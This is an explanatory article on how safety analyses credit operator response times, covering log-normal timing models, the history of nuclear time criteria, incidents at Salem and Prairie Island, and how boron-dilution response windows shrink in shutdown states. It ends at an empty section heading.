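# Operator Response Time Assumptions in Safety Margins

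## What is an operator response time assumption, and how does it enter a safety margin?

An operator response time assumption is a claim that someone will notice a failure and act on it within a stated time. It is part of a safety analysis, which documents the argument and calculations showing that a system stays within safe limits when specified failures occur. Nuclear plants, power grids, aircraft, automated vehicles and plans for supervising AI agents all rely on such assumptions. The responder is often a person, but it can also be an automated monitor, meaning equipment or software that detects a failure and either acts on it or alerts a person. When the analysis counts on a human action to keep the system safe, engineers call it a credited action. The credit includes the response time because the right action doesn't help if it comes too late.

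### One failure, minute by minute

*Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (2022), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) manual for estimating the chance that operators fail at a task, includes a worked example in which a nuclear reactor loses the water supply to its steam generators. These are the vessels in which the reactor's heat boils water for the turbine. The reactor shuts down, but its fuel keeps giving off heat, and the steam generators can't keep removing it with the main pumps stopped and the backup pumps out of service. If the crew cannot restore either supply, it can still "feed and bleed" by opening relief valves on the reactor's own cooling circuit to let hot fluid out while high-pressure pumps push fresh water in.

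The clock starts at the fault, when the feedwater stops. The cue is the alarm, reading or event from which the responder first learns that something is wrong. Other alarms have sounded by then, but they call for other actions. Here the cue is a low water level in three steam generators or high pressure in the reactor's circuit, and the NRC places it 7 to 25 minutes after the fault. Diagnosis and decision take another half minute to 2 minutes, which is quick because a written procedure specifies the trigger. The action takes 7 to 9 minutes more, as the crew stops the coolant pumps, starts the injection system, checks pumps and valve positions, opens the relief valves and confirms the flow. The effect of the action comes later, when the injected water cools the core. The effect must come before the point of no return, after which no action by the responder can prevent the harm, in this case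 damage to the reactor core.

The NRC estimates that a crew can still save the core if it starts feed and bleed within about 20 minutes of the cue, give or take 2. Those 20 minutes are the available time, or response window, which runs from the cue to the latest moment at which an action would still prevent the harm. The required time is how long the responder needs to notice, diagnose, decide and act, which here is 8 to 11 minutes. The time margin is the available time minus the required time, here between 7 and 14 minutes.

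All of these figures apply to one operating state, meaning the configuration in which the system runs, such as full power, shutdown, start-up, maintenance or degraded service. The example starts from full power. The same timeline fits other machines with different labels. In an automated car, the cue may be a takeover request, the vehicle's signal that the driver must resume control (UN rules call it a transition demand).

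### The two relations

Everything else follows from two lines of arithmetic:

- Available time = (fault to point of no return) − (fault to cue) − (action to effect).
- The action succeeds only if required time is less than available time.

The subtractions in the first line are easy to forget, and they can be large. The NRC mentions an operator who must lower a reactor's pressure slowly, by opening and closing a relief valve over about two hours. Suppose the point of no return comes three hours after the fault and the cue comes after ten minutes (both figures are invented). Subtracting the ten minutes and the two hours leaves the crew 50 minutes to understand the problem and start lowering the pressure.

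The NRC instead counts the wait for the effect as part of the required time, so the two hours would be on the other side of the inequality. The margin is the same under both conventions. But an analyst who takes the available time from a document that uses one convention and the required time from one that uses the other will either count the two hours twice or leave them out.

The effect of a late response also depends on the responder's role. Some people must approve each action before the system takes it. If they are slow, the system waits, which is harmless as long as it can stay in a safe fallback state, a condition it can enter without human help and in which the hazard stops growing. Remote assistance for automated vehicles, where staff at a distance answer a vehicle's questions without driving it, can work this way if the vehicle has somewhere safe to stop. Other people monitor a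 system that acts by itself, and may intervene. If they are slow, the action goes ahead and they lose the chance to stop it. Approvers may also approve actions without checking them, and giving them more time does not fix that. Nor does an approval step help where the hazard grows by itself, as when a reactor core heats up while the crew deliberates.

### Why required time is a distribution

Crews take different amounts of time to do the same task. The NRC describes completion times that cluster around a median, with a few crews needing far longer than the rest, and its software does not accept a single number for the required time. Times vary because crews take different paths through the same procedure and staff differ in experience. Someone may also have to fetch a key, walk around a blocked corridor, or wait for a superior's permission. In one NRC illustration, a team needs 30 minutes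 to bring a portable generator into use, but 25 if its members are highly experienced and 40 if they are not.

The usual choice for such data is a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve. It allows no negative times and has a long tail on the slow side. Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, whose work the NRC relies on here, fitted four kinds of curve to crews' completion times from simulator experiments and found that the log-normal fitted best. The distribution has two parameters, the median and the log standard deviation, which measures spread as a ratio rather than in minutes.

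Suppose the median is 6 minutes and the log standard deviation 0.5. Half of all responses then take less than 6 minutes, and one in twenty takes more than about 13.7. The chance of being late is

1 − Φ( ln(available time ÷ 6) ÷ 0.5 ),

where ln is the natural logarithm and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. For a 15-minute window the chance is about 3%. It rises to 15% for 10 minutes and to 45% for 6.4 minutes. That last window deserves a second look. It is longer than the median response, so an analyst who compared one typical time with one window would see a positive margin, and nearly half the responses would miss it.

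These inputs are invented. A real distribution needs data on the task in question, from plant records, simulator runs and operators' own estimates, including those for the slowest crews. The spread matters as much as the median, and published values vary. Dang and Karanki (2014), in *Modeling Operator Actions in Integrated Deterministic-Probabilistic Safety Assessment*, studied a crew that must switch its pumps from an emptying tank to the water collected in the reactor building's sump. They too assumed a median of 6 minutes for the decision, with one crew in twenty needing more than 12, which works out at a log standard deviation of about 0.42. The NRC offers 0.28 as a default, derived from control-room actions, and warns that it may be too optimistic for work elsewhere in the plant. With the median held at 6 minutes, the chance of being late changes as follows:

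| Available time | Log standard deviation 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 3% | 1.5% | 0.05% |
| 10 minutes | 15% | 11% | 3% |
| 6.4 minutes | 45% | 44% | 41% |

The assumed spread in operator response times hardly affects the result when little time is available, but largely determines it when there is ample time. At 15 minutes, the results differ by a factor of about 60. The analyses that look safest therefore depend most on a guess about slow crews.

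An analyst can leave out slow crews without noticing. Kwon and Heo (2022), in *Development of Operator Response Time Model for DICE (Dynamic Integrated Consequence Evaluation)*, simulate a crew with 23 minutes available. Their program randomly draws a diagnosis time between 0 and 19 minutes and an execution time between 0 and 3 minutes. The total never exceeds 22 minutes, so no simulated crew that completes the task is late. The model can account for lateness only through a separate error probability that the analyst supplies beforehand.

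Available time is uncertain too. Engineers usually estimate it by simulating the plant without operator intervention, and the result depends on equipment and starting conditions. In another NRC example, the required time has a median of 20 minutes and the available time has a median of 30. With a log-normal spread on both, the calculated chance that operators respond too late is 0.29%. Treating the available time as exactly 30 minutes lowers that figure to 0.013%, about twenty times less, with no change to the plant or crew.

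### Pass or fail, or a probability

Safety analysts use response times in two ways, and the same number of minutes means something different in each.

One type of assumption is a fixed time used as a pass/fail rule. The American National Standards Institute's *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984), which the institute now lists as historical, gave criteria for the minimum response time an analyst had to assume. If a plant met the time test, its designer could credit the operator with the action. Otherwise, the designer had to assign the action to an automatic protection system or change the plant. The nuclear industry's 15- and 30-minute conventions are also fixed times. A fixed time is set long enough that most slow responses should fit within it, not as a prediction of how fast people are, and a reviewer can check whether a plant meets it. In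 the invented log-normal case, a fixed 15 minutes would cover 97% of responses. But the rule doesn't specify what percentage of responses must be covered, and a plant with one minute to spare passes just as a plant with an hour to spare does.

The other use is in probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how often accidents happen by combining the chances of many separate failures. Here the analyst wants the probability that the response comes late. The NRC keeps this apart from the probability that the crew makes a mistake, such as misreading the situation or opening the wrong valve, and combines the two:

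P(failure) = 1 − (1 − P(mistake)) × (1 − P(late)).

For feed and bleed, the NRC estimates a 0.82% chance that the crew makes a mistake and about a 0.005% chance that it acts too late. The second figure depends on the analysts' judgement that four crews in five would need between 8 and 11 minutes, a log standard deviation of only 0.12. Using the NRC's default of 0.28 instead, with everything else unchanged, raises the chance of being late to about 0.9%, which is nearly 200 times higher and slightly above the chance of a mistake. A judgement built up from one task's procedure steps may well deserve a narrower spread than a general default, but the example includes no crew timings to show that it does. Under an older NRC method, which the manual cites for comparison, the time for the same action counts as "barely adequate" and the total chance of failure is 2%.

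Dang and Karanki show how much assumptions about the slowest crews can change a risk estimate. Their simulation had to divide the continuous range of response times into a few steps. When they assumed that crews slower than the 95th percentile never act, the estimated frequency of core damage for the smaller pipe breaks was 23.5 times higher than in their most detailed version. The cut-off alone produced this difference, though they note that their model does not represent the risk at any actual plant.

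One analysis often includes both uses. In its 2012 guidelines on plant fires, written with the Electric Power Research Institute, the NRC applies the inequality first. If the available time does not exceed the required time, the analyst sets the chance of failure to 1 or leaves the action out of the model. Only actions that pass this test get a finer estimate. Under the guidelines, analysts should also collect a range of crew times, not just an average, especially when the available and required times are close, because a small change in the estimate can then turn a credited action into an impossible one.

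### Two ways for the comparison to go wrong

The available time can be shorter than the analysis assumed if the hazard grows faster, the cue comes later, or the action takes longer to take effect. The NRC also notes that a crew that moves slowly through the early steps of an accident leaves less time for the later ones.

The required time can also be longer than calculated if the crew is tired, distracted or badly understaffed. The feed-and-bleed estimate assumes a full crew, present from the start, with good instruments, a procedure that fits the situation and no other event going on. The NRC's formula for lateness likewise assumes a normal pace without complications.

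Engineers look for errors in the time available by studying the machine and for errors in the response time by studying people, but both kinds affect the chance of being late in the same way. If the times are log-normal, that chance depends on the ratio between their medians. Halving the feed-and-bleed window or doubling the crew's response time raises it from about 1 in 20,000 to 38%. Smaller errors can combine to have the same effect, such as a window 30% shorter than assumed and a response 40% longer.

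## Where do the fixed response times in plant safety come from, and how are they checked?

The best-known fixed response times in nuclear safety began as engineering judgement. Researchers later checked some of them by timing operators. The British regulator acknowledges that its figure is not based on an analysis of how long operators need.

### Item B-17 and the draft standard

In the 1970s, reactor designs relied on operators to deal with certain faults. At some plants, for example, the crew had to switch the emergency pumps by hand to a second source of water before the first tank ran dry. In 1978, the NRC identified a safety issue, *Item B-17*, under which it tried to find a time criterion for such actions and decide which ones plants had to automate.

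In 1982 NRC staff estimated the value of a criterion. They assumed that trained operators fail at about one action in 100 in the stressful first period after a fault and one in 1,000 later, while automatic controls fail once in 10,000 demands. The staff acknowledged that a more careful analysis could change the benefit-to-cost ratio by a factor of 10 to 100 in either direction. The NRC closed the issue in 2000 with no new requirements, citing better operator training, plant-specific simulators, emergency procedures organized around symptoms, and completed risk studies at every operating plant. These may well help crews respond sooner, but none of them sets a specific response time.

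The fixed response times came from an industry standard. An early draft, known as ANSI-N660, sorted faults into categories by frequency and severity, and set a minimum delay for each category between the first alarm and the point at which the designer could rely on operators to act. The delay was 5 minutes for faults of moderate frequency, 10 for infrequent ones and 20 for the rarest and most severe. The designer then had to add at least 45 seconds for each switch or valve operation. A first action with two such operations needed at least 6.5 minutes in the mildest category and 21.5 in the most severe.

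The drafters reasoned that severe faults put operators under more stress and that people take longer to recognize something they rarely see. Both ideas are plausible, but neither explains the choice of 5, 10 or 20. Beare, Crowe and colleagues (1982) called the draft's time constants "arbitrary" in *Criteria for Safety-Related Nuclear Power Plant Operator Actions*, a study for the NRC that compared the draft with real crews.

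### What 24 crews did in a simulator

Real accidents were too rare to supply the data, so Beare and colleagues used a training simulator that was a full copy of a boiling-water reactor's control room. Twenty-four crews from three utilities each faced up to ten malfunctions during their regular refresher training, without knowing which was coming. A computer logged the switches and displays. The researchers measured the time from the first cue to the first significant action that fitted the malfunction. They then estimated the time within which 95% of crews would respond, because the drafters had recommended that percentile.

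| Malfunction | Draft minimum | Median crew | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedwater control failure | 300 s | 12 s | 69 s |
| Loss of shutdown cooling | 300 s | 7 s | 57 s |
| Feedwater pump failure | 300 s | 10 s | 55 s |
| Turbine trip | 300 s | 17 s | 54 s |
| Condenser tube leak | 300 s | 75 s | 322 s |
| Radioactivity in cooling water | 300 s | 112 s | 297 s |
| Loss of condenser vacuum | 300 s | 185 s | 387 s |
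| Loss of off-site power | 600 s | 12 s | 55 s |
| Steam relief valve failure | 600 s | 89 s | 350 s |
| Fuel damage | 1,200 s | 7 s | 22 s |

Most response times were well under the draft minimum, but those for two of the seven moderate-frequency faults exceeded it, and the time for a third fault came within three seconds of it. One of the two that exceeded it, the 387 seconds for loss of condenser vacuum, was timed from the fault because all but one of the crews acted before the alarm sounded. It therefore includes time before anyone had noticed a problem.

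The categories were almost useless for predicting response time. Crews responded fastest to the most severe fault because its alarms were unmistakable and the first steps were simple. They took longer to respond to a relief valve failure, with times ranging from 14 to 262 seconds, because someone had to leave the main control board and read a temperature recorder on a back panel. Beare and colleagues concluded that response time depended on the details of each event, such as how clear the signals were, and that using different constants for different categories was questionable.

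The study can't show whether danger slows people down because, as the researchers acknowledged, nobody in a simulator is in danger. Other features of the set-up probably made the crews look fast. The crews were expecting trouble, and they had four or five members, whereas two or three people usually run a reactor. Timing stopped as soon as any member took a first action, whether or not the response worked. In the feedwater control failure, eight crews did not regain control of the water level in time to prevent an automatic shutdown.

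The results also show how widely response times vary, which strongly affects the chance of being late. The medians and 95th percentiles imply log standard deviations from 0.45 for the condenser vacuum to about 1.3 for shutdown cooling, compared with the NRC's present default of 0.28. Very short times explain part of the gap, because a crew that takes 20 seconds instead of 5 has quadrupled its time but lost only 15 seconds. Some crews were also working in an unfamiliar control room. But even for the four events with medians above a minute, the log standard deviations range from 0.45 to 0.89, so slow crews were much more common here than the default would suggest.

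### From minimum times to tracked times

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) issued the standard in 1984 as ANSI/ANS-58.8, still based mainly on time tests. A working group then began to revise it. According to a 1991 conference abstract, *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions*, the group reviewed newer industry data to find out whether the time tests were valid or whether the tests, or the philosophy behind them, needed to change.

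The revised edition appeared in 1994. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *A Study of Time Response for Safety-Related Operator Actions*, give its figures as 5, 10 and 20 minutes for diagnosis, then 1, 3 or 5 minutes for the action, plus one minute per manipulation. They trace the numbers to simulator measurements from 1984, done for the Electric Power Research Institute and by the reactor maker Westinghouse, and describe them as 95% estimates pooled across plants. But the figures of 5, 10 and 20 minutes were already in the draft that Beare and colleagues examined in 1982, so the later measurements can't have been their source, though they may have supported them.

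Lee and colleagues, who work for a Korean plant designer, also compare the times credited under different conventions for a break in the letdown line, a pipe that draws coolant out of the reactor circuit. Under the 1994 standard, if one manipulation ends the event, an analyst can credit the operator's action after 7 minutes when the break is classed as a moderate-frequency event and after 14 when it is classed as infrequent. The NRC accepted 10 minutes for the American reference design behind the Korean reactors, while the Korean analyses assume 30. This range reflects the analysts' conventions rather than differences between crews. Lee and colleagues consider a uniform 30 minutes too conservative, but they would want to verify that the shorter times suit Korea's operating plants before anyone used them there.

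The 1994 edition of the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* was also narrow in scope, setting minimum times only for accidents that cause an automatic reactor trip (an emergency shutdown). This leaves out faults in a reactor that is already shut down, such as an accidental dilution of the neutron-absorbing boron in its coolant.

The current edition, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), covers how to identify, calculate, validate, track and document the time requirements for "time-limited manual actions". Its title no longer includes the word "design", and its stated scope no longer mentions minimum intervals. It treats a response time as something a plant must keep proving throughout its life, since a new procedure, a smaller crew or a relocated valve can make an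 old measurement wrong. The society reaffirmed the edition in 2024.

### Thirty minutes in Britain

In *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) tells its inspectors that a plant should need no human intervention for about 30 minutes after a safety system has started. ONR adds that the period is "not based on a systematic analysis" of the time operators need. The period is meant to make designers build safety systems large enough to cope alone for a while, for instance with enough stored cooling water. The premise is that people are most likely to make mistakes just after a fault, when they face a mass of alarms and don't yet understand what has happened.

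The rule works as a floor under the calculated response. ONR expects the analyst to estimate when the crew will be ready to act, but the analyst may not credit any action before 30 minutes have passed. With every time counted from the alert:

- Start of credited action = 30 minutes, or the time when the crew is ready, whichever is later.
- End of credited action = start + time to carry out the action.
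- The design passes if the end comes before the last moment at which the safety system can start and still bring the plant to a safe condition.

In an invented example, a crew needs 12 minutes to diagnose a fault and 8 to act, and the safety system must be running within 35 minutes. The crew would probably finish at 20 minutes, with 15 to spare. Under the rule, the action is assumed to start at 30 minutes and finish at 38, three minutes too late, so the designer must automate it or change the plant. If the system could wait 45 minutes, the design would pass with 7 minutes left over. The calculation would also leave out the 18 minutes between the crew being ready to act at 12 minutes and the start of credit at 30. ONR treats those 18 minutes as a margin for uncertainty in the modelling and tells inspectors to consider whether they are enough. It also regards it as good practice to test whether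 a foreseeable delay would cause a cliff-edge effect.

Similar numbers appear in international guidance, but the details differ. The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association starts its 30 minutes at the fault, whereas ONR starts them when the operator learns of it. If the alarm comes ten minutes after the fault, the European version leaves the crew only 20 minutes. The International Atomic Energy Agency gives 30 minutes for control-room actions and 60 for actions elsewhere in the plant as example minimums, and expects the designer to justify the time for the specific reactor. ONR warns that 60 minutes may not be enough. When the control room sends someone out, ONR wants analysts to allow at least 30 minutes for diagnosis, then add time for communication, travel and the work itself.

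ONR also allows shorter times where there is little to diagnose. Its example is a crane driver who is already controlling the load, gets a clear alarm and only has to stop the crane. Licensees of existing plants can ask for exceptions case by case, with evidence that operators have enough time and that automating the action is not reasonably practicable. The rule doesn't apply to probabilistic risk assessment, where ONR wants best estimates.

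### How a response to an alarm earns credit in a chemical plant

Chemical engineers start with the process instead of a standard delay. Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, take the definition of process safety time from IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic safety systems in the process industries. It is the time from a failure in the process or its control system to the hazardous event, if the safety function does not act. For alarms they calculate it as

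process safety time = (hazardous value − alarm value) ÷ rate of change.

One of their alarms sounds when the gas leaving a compressor reaches 80 °C, and the limit is 120 °C. If the temperature rose by 4 °C a minute (an invented rate), the process safety time would be 10 minutes. The formula measures this time from the alarm, but the standard measures it from the failure, so an analyst who uses the standard's definition must still subtract the time between the failure and the alarm.

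Akintoye and Harrow applied the method to a distillation column and its compressor, and checked the results in a dynamic simulation of the plant. They compared the resulting times with the minimum of 20 to 30 minutes recommended for a safety alarm in guidance by the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association. The times in all three scenarios that they show in detail fell well short. Operators would still see those alarms, but the safety analysis could not count them as independent layers of protection, so the hazards needed automatic shutdown functions.

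*Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, guidance that followed the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield oil depot in England, describes layer of protection analysis, which multiplies the frequency of a fault by the failure probability credited to each layer that stands between it and the accident. If a fault occurs once in ten years and operators miss one alarm in ten, the calculated accident frequency is about once a century. If the operators can't actually prevent the accident, it happens about once in ten years, and the analysis makes the plant look ten times safer than it is.

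For that reason, the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an American industry body, sets conditions. Bridges (2017), in *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations*, summarizes them:

- The response must be independent of the fault and of the other layers. The operator whose mistake started the event can't also be the one who is counted on to correct it.
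- The operator must be capable of it, which includes being fast enough and strong enough to close the valve. The response must also be valid for the operating state in question, such as start-up or shutdown.
- The site must test the response periodically and keep data to support the claimed failure probability.
- Someone must audit those tests.

Bridges, a consultant, adds that the operator should need at most half of the process safety time. The time allowed for the response should also exceed 5 minutes if all the work is in the control room, and 10 minutes if someone has to go into the plant. These minimums are much lower than the 20 to 30 minutes that Akintoye and Harrow used. An alarm that sounds 12 minutes before the hazard, with 6 minutes allowed for a control-room response, meets Bridges's limits but clearly fails Akintoye and Harrow's. Neither minimum is supported by measurements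 of operators. Akintoye and Harrow cite industry guidance, and Bridges presents his as what "we want".

There is more agreement about the failure probability. Bridges wants operators to practice enough to keep the chance of failing to act in time below 0.1. The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) uses the same figure as its dividing line in *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*. A company may claim that an alarm and its operator reduce risk by a factor of up to 10 as a low-integrity function. If it claims more, HSE treats the combination as a safety instrumented system, which brings it under the British edition of IEC 61511. HSE does not specify how reliable an operator is at any particular task, so the company has to supply that evidence.

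A site needs 29 consecutive successful drills to claim, with 95% confidence, that the probability of a failed response is below 0.1. Bridges suggests that one drill per operator per alarm per year may be necessary, and at that rate a site with 15 operators would complete 29 drills for an alarm in two years. Claiming a probability below 0.01 would take 299 drills without a failure, or about 20 years at the same site. Human responses are seldom credited with reducing risk by more than a factor of ten, and the number of drills required is one good reason to keep that limit. Bridges also lets a company replace drills with expert judgement after the first year or two, although he ranks that as the least robust of his four validation methods.

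### Checking a required time

For nuclear plants, ONR lists task analysis, simulation and observation as ways to find the required time. Task analysis breaks the response into steps and identifies what each one needs. In a walk-through, operators then go through the steps where they would carry them out, while someone times them. This is cheap, and it reveals problems such as a missing key or a valve that nobody can reach. But everyone in a walk-through already knows what the problem is, so the measured time doesn't include diagnosis.

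Timed simulator runs include the diagnosis, and several crews are necessary because the slow ones matter most. If a plant tests three crews, there is an 86% chance that none of them is among the slowest 5%. With 24 crews, the number Beare and colleagues had, the chance is still 29%. They therefore fitted a log-normal curve to the results and read the 95th percentile from it, which works only if the curve also fits crews that nobody observed. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which ran the research programme, later sponsored a computer model. *Safety-related operator actions* describes the model's output as a probability distribution of the time to complete an action correctly.

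A measured time also needs an allowance for mistakes, because a crew that skips a step has to notice the omission and go back. In Beare and colleagues' limited data, the omission rate was above 5%. If each of ten steps independently had a 5% chance of being skipped, about four crews in ten would miss at least one, and a trial that timed only error-free runs would exclude those crews.

A drill also cannot reproduce everything else going on in the plant. *LOPA Validating Human IPLs and IEs* (2011), a paper on alarm responses in chemical plants, points out that workers almost always have other tasks under way when an alarm sounds, and that nobody can predict what state the rest of the process will be in.

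### Salem and Prairie Island

The NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997) describes two plants whose owners changed what they expected of operators without enough support for the new times. The required time was in doubt at Salem Unit 2 in New Jersey, and the available time was in doubt at Prairie Island in Minnesota.

The Salem case concerned switching pumps from an emptying storage tank to recirculated water, the kind of switchover that had helped to prompt Item B-17. Flow to the core should not stop during the switchover. The NRC had approved a design in which some valves moved automatically and the crew carried out more than ten manual actions after a low-level alarm. In March 1996 the company rewrote its emergency procedures in a way that amounted to a new switchover design. The new procedures gave operators less time and, in some cases, would interrupt flow to the core. For a small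 pipe break, the company assumed that operators would have 11.3 minutes.

The hardest case, which set the limit, was one in which the valve between the tank and a set of pumps failed to close automatically. The procedures contained extra steps for that failure, but the simulator could not model it, and the company's crew trials for the new response time omitted those steps. The analysis also left out plausible operator errors that would have lengthened the response.

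A few extra steps can greatly increase the share of crews that miss a time limit this tight. Suppose crews in the trials had taken a median of 7 minutes (an invented figure), with the NRC's default spread. About 4% would have missed the 11.3-minute limit, and 21% would have missed it if the extra steps had added 2 minutes.

The Prairie Island plant had an emergency intake line, built to survive an earthquake, that was supposed to bring in enough river water for the cooling pumps. A test in November 1995 showed that the line could not deliver the flow stated in the safety analysis, even at normal river levels. To compensate, the company relied on operators to shut off nonessential uses of cooling water after an earthquake. They would need time to do this, so the company assumed that an intake canal, which had not been built to withstand earthquakes, would remain usable for at least an hour,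 and that the river would not fall to its low level during that hour.

The usual calculation works out how long the plant can wait for operators to act. The company worked backward, starting with the time the crew needed and adopting an assumption about the canal that would allow that much time. The NRC objected that the plant's safety analysis had never evaluated the canal for this purpose, and that operators could cause new failures by shutting off the wrong equipment or forgetting to shut off the right equipment. It took enforcement action, including a civil penalty.

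The NRC listed nine points that its reviews of such changes typically cover:

1. the specific actions required
2. harsh conditions in which people may have to work
3. the routes they take in and out
4. written procedures
5. training and qualifications
6. extra staff or equipment
7. the information and instruments that show whether the action is necessary and whether it has worked
8. the ability to recover from plausible errors, and the time this takes
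9. the significance of the action for risk

Only the eighth mentions time, but most of the others affect how long the action takes in a real plant. Salem's trials failed on the eighth, and a walk-through would have helped little because the missing steps belonged to a failure that the trials did not include.

Changing a response time could require approval in advance because the time was part of what the NRC had licensed. Each plant's original safety analysis described its safety systems and the few operator actions that the agency had accepted, with their times. Under the rules in force in 1997, a company needed prior approval for any change that might make an analysed accident more likely or more harmful, create a new kind of accident, or reduce the margin of safety. Giving the crew less time could do any of these, because they might finish too late, or hurry and make a mistake that nobody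 had analysed. The NRC cited all three grounds at Salem.

The NRC used the 1984 standard as a guide to reasonable response times when judging such changes, but companies could substitute their own figures if they had analysed human performance. The NRC was stricter about manual actions that replaced automatic protection of a plant's safety limits. It expected few of those to be acceptable, and only temporarily, until the company had repaired the automatic system.

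A change that needed approval could still be acceptable, and some changes to operator actions did not need approval. The NRC let one company add manual steps to a system for taking samples after an accident. The system was not directly involved in controlling the accident, and the plant had other ways to take the samples if an operator got the steps wrong.

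## How does an operating state left out of the analysis shorten the available time?

An available time holds only for the operating state for which it was calculated. For example, when a reactor is already shut down, draining part of its coolant for maintenance can cut the time to respond to boron dilution by more than half. Boron dilution is an unplanned flow of pure water into the coolant, which needs dissolved boron to keep the reactor shut down.

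### Why plain water can restart a reactor

A reactor runs on a chain reaction in which splitting atoms release neutrons, some of which split more atoms. When each split causes on average exactly one more, the reaction sustains itself and the reactor is critical. Below that level, the reaction dies away. Operators keep a shut-down reactor below that level with control rods, which absorb neutrons. In a pressurized-water reactor, they also use boron, another absorber, which circulates in the coolant as boric acid.

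Shutdown margin measures how far the reactor is from critical. With a margin of 1%, each generation of neutrons is about 1% smaller than the last. Unborated water dilutes the boron, which shrinks the margin. Just after refuelling, when the fuel is fresh, dilution alone can make the core critical even with every control rod inserted, a problem the NRC took up as Generic Issue 22. The crew then has no rods left to drop, so it can only stop the water and restore the boron, which takes time.

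Boron dilution is much less of a worry at full power, where it raises the power until automatic systems shut the reactor down. *Unmitigated Boron Dilution Events in a PWR* (Henninger and Woodruff, 1982) modelled a plant that was already shut down and had no automatic system to back up the operators.

The US licensing criterion appears in the NRC's *Nonconservative Inputs for Boron Dilution Event Analysis* (1993). If operators have to act during hot standby, hot shutdown or cold shutdown, they must have at least 15 minutes between the dilution alarm and the total loss of shutdown margin. This period starts at the alarm, not at the start of the dilution, and ends at criticality, although the fuel may survive it.

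### The time to criticality

Suppose pure water enters a well-mixed volume V at a rate Q, and coolant leaves at the same rate. Each minute the outflow carries away a fraction Q/V of the boron that remains, so the concentration C falls exponentially from its starting value C0:

dC/dt = −(Q/V) C, which gives C(t) = C0 e^(−Qt/V).

The reactor becomes critical when C reaches the critical concentration Cc. Solving for the time gives

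t = (V/Q) ln(C0/Cc).

The time is proportional to the volume of water and inversely proportional to the flow. For the available time, C0 gives way to the concentration at which the alarm sounds. (The time it takes to close a valve must still come off the result.)

In an illustrative case, water enters at 0.757 cubic metres (200 US gallons) a minute. The boron concentration starts at 1,100 parts per million (ppm), and the reactor becomes critical at 1,000 ppm. The alarm sounds at 1,050 ppm, when half of that margin is gone. Running a second pump doubles the flow.

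| Water in the system | Pumps | Start to criticality | Alarm to criticality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270 m³ | One | 34.0 min | 17.4 min |
| 270 m³ | Two | 17.0 min | 8.7 min |
| 100 m³ | One | 12.6 min | 6.4 min |
| 100 m³ | Two | 6.3 min | 3.2 min |

Only the full system with one pump meets the 15-minute criterion, with 2.4 minutes to spare. An analyst who studied only that state would approve the design. The drained system with one pump leaves 6.4 minutes, and nearly half of the invented crews in the earlier log-normal example took longer than that.

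With the system drained, an earlier alarm alone would not meet the criterion, because the crew would have only 12.6 minutes even if it sounded the instant the water began to flow. Meeting the criterion requires a lower flow, more water in the system or a higher starting boron concentration. If the alarm stayed set at half the margin, that concentration would have to be about 1,240 ppm. Comanche Peak in Texas, whose dilution alarm might have come later than its analysis assumed, adopted a flow limit as one interim option, allowing only one makeup pump to be lined up in cold shutdown.

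Setting the alarm at half the margin is also fairly generous. The alarm usually relies on neutron detectors, whose count rate is roughly inversely proportional to the remaining margin. The count doubles by the time half the margin is gone and rises steeply only near the end. According to the NRC, plants usually set these alarms at about 3 to 10 times the background count, when only a third to a tenth of the margin is left. In the illustrative case, the crew would then have 11 to 3.5 minutes with the system full and 4.1 to 1.3 minutes with it drained.

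### The same reactor in seven states

The illustrative volumes are close to real ones. In the *Millstone Unit No. 3 Boron Dilution Analysis* (1990), engineers at a Connecticut plant assumed a flow of 150 gallons (about 0.57 cubic metres) a minute and analysed each operating state separately.

| Operating state | Mixing volume | Time for the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Power, manual rod control | 280 m³ | 78 min after reactor trip |
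| Start-up | 280 m³ | 83 min after reactor trip |
| Hot standby | 251 m³ | At least 15 min, secured by a boron limit |
| Hot shutdown | 120 m³ | At least 15 min, secured by a boron limit |
| Cold shutdown, filled | 120 m³ | At least 15 min, secured by a boron limit |
| Cold shutdown, drained | 103 m³ | At least 15 min, or isolate the water sources |
| Refuelling | Not analysed | Isolate the water sources |

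The largest drop, between hot standby and hot shutdown, occurs before operators drain any coolant. In hot standby, at least one main coolant pump mixes the coolant in most of the system. In hot shutdown, the analysis assumes that only the smaller residual heat removal system is circulating water, which leaves much of the coolant unmixed. The formula uses only the volume that mixes, which a level gauge does not show.

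For the shutdown states, the engineers set the time at 15 minutes and worked backward to the shutdown margin needed to provide it. Prairie Island's owner also worked backward, but its result depended on an unproven canal. At Millstone, the result was a proposed operating limit that the crew could check by measuring boron. If the crew drained the system but still followed the limit for a filled one, the available time would fall in proportion to the volume, from 15 minutes to about 12.8. The engineers therefore calculated a separate limit for the drained state.

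All the times in the table also depend on the plant's alignment, that is, which valves are open and which pumps are connected. The assumed flow of 150 gallons a minute is valid only while one valve stays locked closed. For refuelling, where the criterion is 30 minutes instead of 15, the engineers calculated no time and relied on procedures to keep unborated water out. This is sensible if the procedures work, but locked valves also make it harder to add water or refill the system, so the analysis allowed staff to open them under supervision while someone continuously monitored the shutdown margin.

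The amount of water that mixes is uncertain. Henninger and Woodruff took their plant's data from the safety report for Zion, in Illinois. The report's estimate was 91 minutes from the start of the dilution to criticality, assuming that all the coolant up to the rim of the reactor vessel mixed. They calculated that the time would be 75 minutes if only the water in the vessel mixed. Their computer simulation gave 80 minutes with the vessel closed, though they suspected that an artificial flow in the model had shortened the time. An error of this size hardly matters when the crew has more than an hour, but it would use up the whole reserve in the 17.4-minute case.

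### How dilutions actually happened

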